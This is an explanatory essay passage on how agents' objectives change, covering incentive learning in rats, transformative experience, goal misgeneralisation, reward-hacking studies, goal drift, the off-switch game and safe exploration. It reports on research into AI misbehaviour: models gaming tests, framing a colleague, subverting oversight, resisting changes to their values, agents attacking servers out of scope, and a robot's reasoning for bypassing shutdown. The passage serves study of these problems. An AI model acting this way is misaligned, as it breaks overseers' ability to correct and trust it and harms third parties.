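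Hungry rats worked harder for a food only if they had previously eaten it while hungry. Hungry rats without that experience pressed a lever about as much as if they had been full, though they knew how to get the food and needed it. Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning*. A rat has to learn how good a food is in a particular state before that state affects how hard the rat will work for the food.

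The same holds when a food becomes less attractive. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson reported an experiment in which rats pressed a lever for sugar water and were then made ill after drinking it. The rats kept pressing the lever. They pressed less only after tasting the sugar again, which was how they found out that nausea had changed its taste.

Although deciding to work for a food seems to require experience, an animal's attraction to a signal can change without it. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant an unpleasantly strong squirt of salt water in the mouth, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. The rats immediately approached the lever and nibbled at it, before they had tasted salt in their new state.

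In incentive learning, exploration helps change what an animal pursues. A rat that never tries a food while hungry won't learn to work harder for it. But the rat's need for nourishment doesn't change, and neither does the way its body responds to sugar after an illness. The rat learns the value of a particular food from its own reaction to the taste, much as the robot learns what a person wants from the person's answer.

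### Choosing to want something else

People sometimes know beforehand that an experience will change what they want. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people can't know what having a first child will be like for them until they do it, and that it may change what they care about most. This makes it hard to choose rationally, because they don't know how much they will value the result or whether their present or later preferences should decide.

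Suppose someone could know how much they would value life with and without children. By their present preferences, a life without children is worth 8 and life as a parent is worth 5. By the preferences they would have as a parent, a life without children is worth 3 and life as a parent is worth 9. A person who uses only their present preferences will stay childless, just as the robot refuses to rewrite its objective. A person who judges each life by the preferences they would have while living it compares 8 with 9 and has a child. But it isn't clear that a point means the same thing before and after the change.

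Paul suggests that people can choose based on whether they want to discover what a new life and new preferences would be like. This would make exploration itself a reason to risk a change of objective. Some critics reply that people can learn enough from statistics and other people's accounts to choose in the usual way. Richard Pettigrew has proposed giving weight to the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, though someone still has to set the weights.

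Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) examines slower changes. One example is a student who takes a music class to learn to love classical music. The student doesn't yet hear what others value in it, and may need small rewards to keep listening. When a symphony bores them, the student takes the boredom as a sign that they have more to learn, whereas someone who only wanted entertainment would turn the music off.

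One could object that the student already wanted to be a cultured person, so only a subgoal has changed. The philosopher Galen Strawson raised a more general problem for the idea that people create their own values. If a new value follows from the old ones, it isn't new, and if it doesn't, the person had no reason to adopt it. Callard replies that people can act on reasons they only partly understand and expect to understand better later. The student judges their present taste by the standard of the music lover they hope to become.

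For the robot, this would mean treating its own objective as a poor first attempt at a better one. An assistance game gives the robot an outside standard, which is what a person wants. Callard's student has no person whose wants set the standard, though teachers can help. It is hard to say what observation would show the student that they were aspiring to the wrong thing.

### Which changes need exploration?

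The routes differ in what sets off a change and in what ends up changing.

| Route | What sets it off | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | Exploration, or being told | The estimate of what someone wants |
| Ontological crisis | Usually exploration | The objective, by translation |
| Circular preferences | Reflection | At least one preference |
| Threats and bargains | Reflection on what others will do | The objective, for the sake of the old one |
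| Outer process | Outside pressure | The agent's reward, but not the measure of fitness |
| Counting experiences | Experience, chosen or not | The preferences |
| Incentive learning | Tasting the food | The value of a food, but not the need for it |
| Transformative experience | The experience itself | What the person cares about most |
| Aspiration | Practice, usually with guidance | A final value, according to Callard |

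An agent's objective can change without exploration. The agent can discover by reasoning alone that its preferences are circular, or developers can change its reward while it does nothing. Exploration also isn't enough to change an objective. The robot in the assistance game explores well and learns a lot, but its objective stays the same because its designers made it treat everything it learns as information about someone else's wishes.

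An agent also needs a way to turn what it observes into a new preference before an observation can change its objective. In de Blanc's corridor this was a translation method, and in the robot that got used to the hall it was a rule for counting. Neither agent chose its rule. A designer could let an agent revise such a rule, but the agent would then need another rule for deciding which revisions to accept. Similarly, people don't choose the tastes and habits they start with, though the music student did choose to take the class.

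## Do AI systems revise their objectives in practice, and should they?

An AI system can end up aiming at something its developers never chose, even though they wrote its training objective. The best-known early example comes from *CoinRun*, a simple video game in which a character has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

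Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, like the robot that would pour tea into a blue vase. They infer an agent's goal from its behaviour with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto P(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

Here τ is a record of what the agent did and R is a possible goal. In the training levels, an agent seeking the coin and one heading right do the same things, so observing more of these levels doesn't change the odds between the two goals. A single level in which the coin has moved can change them. Suppose an agent seeking the coin would run past it in 5% of such levels, and an agent heading right would do so in 90%. Starting from even odds, one run past the coin makes it 95% likely that the agent is heading right.

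Exploring more during training wouldn't have corrected the agents, because every level they could have explored had the coin at the end. The researchers had to change the levels. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agents went for it much more reliably, and more variety helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could then find coins wherever they were placed.

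Variety worked more slowly in another game, where a mouse learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around that corner, but the mouse kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

A subgoal can also turn into a goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to collect keys and use them to open chests, but rewarded them only for opening chests. During training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned them nothing.

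*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that came to pursue the coin after further learning in new levels without reward information. An agent can learn from such levels that the coin and the end of the level are distinct, but not which of the two the designers meant to reward. Its choice of the coin must therefore have come from its earlier training or from the design of its algorithm.

### When reward hacking spreads

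*Reward hacking* means earning a reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that had learned such tricks in coding tasks also misbehaved outside coding. Jose and Stastny (2026) write in *Shallow Beliefs* that such models reason about undesirable goals, cooperate with malicious actors and try to subvert oversight. Researchers call this spread from a narrow lesson to broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

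In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download. In some runs, the researchers described the tricks in the prompt and asked the model not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. In other runs, they gave no hints in the prompt but first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the tricks. Both Olmo models then learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

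The table shows how often the Olmo models from these runs misbehaved afterwards. In one of the six tests, an AI assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for misconduct.

| | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 6.3% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 5.7% | 15% |

In the worst run, the framing test contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points, so most of the misbehaviour was of one kind. A comparison 7B model that could not cheat in training also became slightly more misaligned, so the 7B increase is less certain than it looks. Golechha and colleagues conclude that reward hacking appeared consistently in their experiments but wider misalignment did not.

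Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in a different model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Their misbehaviour rose as they began to cheat, but it did not rise in models that never learned to cheat.

The instructions given during training greatly affected misalignment. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable in this case, the model still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that had never cheated. By contrast, Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the model in advance that such cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model defended this view even in a debate,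 but once it had learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had not trained on the documents. Its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on an average of ten measures, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

Jose and Stastny suspect that text prediction had already taught the model to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that the documents were too few to undo this. But documents could create a new association. After training on about 19,000 documents that linked cheating with judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to cheat also judged actions this way more often. A model's stated beliefs can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change its behaviour.

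Training a model to follow written rules didn't prevent reward hacking in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026). Khursheed, Morris and Roger taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a short constitution whose rules included never gaming an evaluation. They then trained models with and without the constitution on coding tasks that could be passed by hacking. The original model's hack rate on one set of impossible tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with the constitution learned to hack too. Rewarding them during this training for following the constitution didn't reduce the hacking. The models with the constitution still hacked less than the original on written tasks unlike those in training, so the rules had some lasting effect.

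The reward function didn't change during reinforcement learning in these experiments. The models found flaws in it through trial and error, and training on the results then changed how some of them behaved elsewhere. This may mean that their internal goals changed, but the tests can't confirm it. A model might frame a colleague in a staged scenario out of learned habit rather than because of a lasting goal.

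### Choosing what to practise

Some researchers deliberately build agents that generate and pursue their own goals. Desvaux and colleagues call this kind of exploration *autotelic*. The agents on the simulated island explored this way when they invented sports.

Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built an agent that decides what to practise. It is a small language model in a text world, where it needs water to grow a plant, a plant to grow a herbivore and a herbivore to grow a carnivore. It has 25,000 goals to choose from, but 80% are impossible with the objects available, and only about 25 involve carnivores. A second copy of the model estimates the agent's chance of success, C, at each goal g. Apart from some random choices, the agent picks goals in proportion to how much this estimate has changed:

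$$\text{ALP}(g) = \big|\,C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{before}}(g)\,\big|$$

ALP stands for absolute learning progress. If the agent's estimated success at growing plants has risen from 20% to 50%, plant goals get a value of 0.3. Picking up objects, which the agent already does 95% of the time, gets 0 because its success is no longer changing, and impossible goals get 0 for the same reason. A fall counts as much as a rise, so the agent also returns to skills it is losing. The estimator learns which goals have similar meanings, so practice with one plant changes its estimates for others.

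During 500,000 practice episodes, the MAGELLAN agent learned to succeed at least 90% of the time in every category. No other method did this unless people had grouped the goals beforehand. But people had supplied MAGELLAN's list of goals, its test of success and its rule for choosing goals. Desvaux and colleagues describe an earlier system, *IMAGINE*, that can go beyond such a list by recombining phrases it has learned into new goals, such as "grasp red cat". Its designers still built in the drive to invent and practise goals.

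An automated process can also change the rule by which an agent learns. Engineers normally write the loss that turns an agent's experience into changes in its policy. In the *Nature* paper *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) instead used a neural network that began with random weights. Many agents used this network to learn, each in its own environment. The method then measured how well the agents did and calculated how to adjust the network so that the agents would do better.

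The resulting rule, *DiscoRL*, outperformed many human-designed rules and also worked in games that weren't used to discover it. The agents made some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, and these contained information about what would happen soon, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's actions would be.

The loss is part of the training objective, so in this case an automated process rewrote part of that objective. But people chose the environments, the rewards and the measure of performance, and the process adjusted the rule only to improve performance by that measure.

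### Drifting away from a task

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time, which can happen even when its weights stay fixed. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents run a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received news reports and emails that put pressure on them to pursue the opposite goal but contained no order to switch.

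The researchers measured drift by how much pressure reduced the share of money going to the right stocks. A fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores of 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

In a harder test, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions later. The longer they did so, the more they drifted from the emissions goal afterwards. They usually drifted more by failing to sell the wrong stocks than by buying new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with minimal drift after more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profit.

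The length of the record doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message repeating a single token, the agents generally drifted much less. They drifted more when the record contained many earlier replies of random text. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier replies, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) also plays down the role of length, describing agents that ran a simulated vending-machine business and sometimes broke down, with no clear link to how full their context was.

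Newer models resist this kind of pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models from 2025, which kept to the profit goal for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted. But when other models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 was consistently resilient across the tests. Some of the others identified the correct goal but failed to pursue it effectively.

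Some models also failed to change goals when they should have. Menon and colleagues had agents pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. An agent that follows the pattern of its own history can therefore wrongly keep a goal as well as wrongly abandon one, and in neither case has it discovered anything wrong with the goal.

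Goal drift can be hard to tell from sensible adaptation. If the kitchen robot washes a cup for the tea, then the other cups, then the sink, each step looks reasonable, but the robot never makes the tea. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a second agent trained to detect and correct such drift as it happens. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that testers still lack a standard criterion for goal drift.

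Models can also resist changes to their goals. Arike and colleagues cite training tests in which some models acted to keep their current values without being instructed to.

### Who rewrites a deployed model's aims?

Developers openly revise the stated aims of deployed models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. The revised text can affect a model only through training or instructions, and Khursheed's experiments suggest that a model's behaviour may not follow its written rules.

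| Case | What changed | What changed it | What people set |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CoinRun* | The internal goal | Training in levels that were too alike | The reward and the levels |
| Emergent misalignment | Behaviour far beyond coding | Rewards for cheating | The tests the model had to pass |
| MAGELLAN | The goals it practises | Its estimated learning progress | The list of goals, the test of success and the rule for choosing |
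| DiscoRL | The learning rule | A search across many agents | The environments, the rewards and the measure of performance |
| Goal drift | The goal the agent pursues | Its history and outside pressure | The instructions |
| Model Spec | The stated aims | OpenAI | The whole document |

None of these systems replaced its overall objective in response to evidence, found through its own exploration, that the objective was mistaken. Researchers disagree about whether anyone should build a system that could do so.

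### Does uncertainty keep an agent open to correction?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the off-switch game to propose leaving an agent uncertain about its objective, so that it has a reason to accept correction. The main objection is that this reason weakens as the agent learns.

Suppose the robot's belief about the value of its plan, U, is a bell curve with an average of 1 point and a standard deviation of σ. If the robot acts immediately, it expects 1 point. If it waits, a person who always judges correctly will allow the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the benefit of waiting is

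$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - 1$$

The benefit is smaller if the person sometimes allows a bad plan or stops a good one.

| Standard deviation σ | Person always right | Person wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.10 |

At first, the robot should wait even for someone who makes mistakes. If σ starts at 10 and each observation of the person's wishes has a standard deviation of 10, σ falls to 1 after 99 observations. By then, a robot that expects the person to make mistakes would estimate that bypassing the switch is better. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise finds that a robot has less reason to accept being switched off if it is too certain of what someone wants and knows that they are irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* proves that when the person's rationality is limited, the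 robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. It leaves open whether designers could give the robot initial beliefs that favour waiting.

A robot that is confident in a wrong estimate of what people want still needs correction, even if a robot with an accurate estimate arguably needs less.

Designers could instead treat shutdown as a separate instruction, as *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) does. The robot's preferences about shutdown shouldn't depend on its preferences about its work, and it should neither block nor cause its own shutdown. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. Non-Archimedean utilities allow one value to outweigh any amount of another, which for the kitchen robot could mean that no amount of tea makes up for disobeying a command to stop.

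### An AI that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would rather not build such agents at all. They argue that current training methods can produce agents that deceive people or try to preserve themselves, and that the danger justifies precautions now. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes building a *Scientist AI* instead, which would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. It could help human researchers and act as a guardrail against dangerous actions by agents that other people build.

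A Scientist AI would give up the ability to run experiments on its own to settle questions that observation can't. In the kitchen with the faulty wiring, it could work out that turning on the lamp would be informative, but a person would have to decide to do it. This gives people control over each experiment but slows learning. Approving MAGELLAN's 500,000 practice episodes one by one, for example, would be impractical. A guardrail also has to judge unfamiliar actions, for which it may have little evidence.

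### The case for open-ended systems

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that any superhuman AI must keep producing things that are both new to people and possible for them to learn from. Their definition depends on an observer who tries to predict the system's output. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting what the system produces at time T, after watching it until an earlier time t. The system is *novel* if, for every T, there is some later time T′ such that

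$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

It is *learnable* if watching for longer, until some time t′ between t and T, always helps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t', T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t, T)]$$

An *open-ended* system is both novel and learnable, which excludes a television showing white noise (not learnable) and a robot that always makes the same cup of tea (not novel).

This definition covers what a system produces, not what it aims at. A system could keep making discoveries under a fixed objective, just as MAGELLAN learned new skills under a fixed rule for choosing goals. So even if superhuman AI has to be open-ended, it may not need to revise its own objective. Open-endedness makes oversight harder, because an overseer who stops studying a system that keeps producing novel outputs will get worse at predicting it. Hughes and colleagues expect research on open-ended AI to become increasingly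 important for safety.

### Exploring where mistakes are real

Some mistakes an agent makes while exploring are irreversible. Suppose each new action the kitchen robot tries has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire. After 1,000 such actions, the chance of at least one fire is 63%. Practising as often as MAGELLAN's agent would cause about 500 fires. This would do no harm in a simulator, but in a real kitchen the robot needs limits on what it may try, such as having to ask before it does anything it can't undo. Those limits may also prevent the robot from ever discovering some of its mistakes.

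Khursheed and colleagues cite two incidents from 2026 in which agents broke rules they knew. OpenAI agents attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. A Claude model kept attacking real targets while arguing that they were simulated. Khursheed and colleagues think training that rewards breaking rules could be one cause. The incidents show the danger of relying on an agent's own judgement about where it may experiment, even though these agents weren't necessarily exploring to learn. Limits in the surrounding software and network apply whether or not the agent thinks its targets are real.

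A simulator is safer, but it contains only the variations its designers included. Langosco and colleagues could move the coin in 2% of the levels because they already suspected what else the agents might be learning. If an agent's goal and the intended one produce the same behavior in every simulated level, people may not notice the difference until the agent is acting in the real world.
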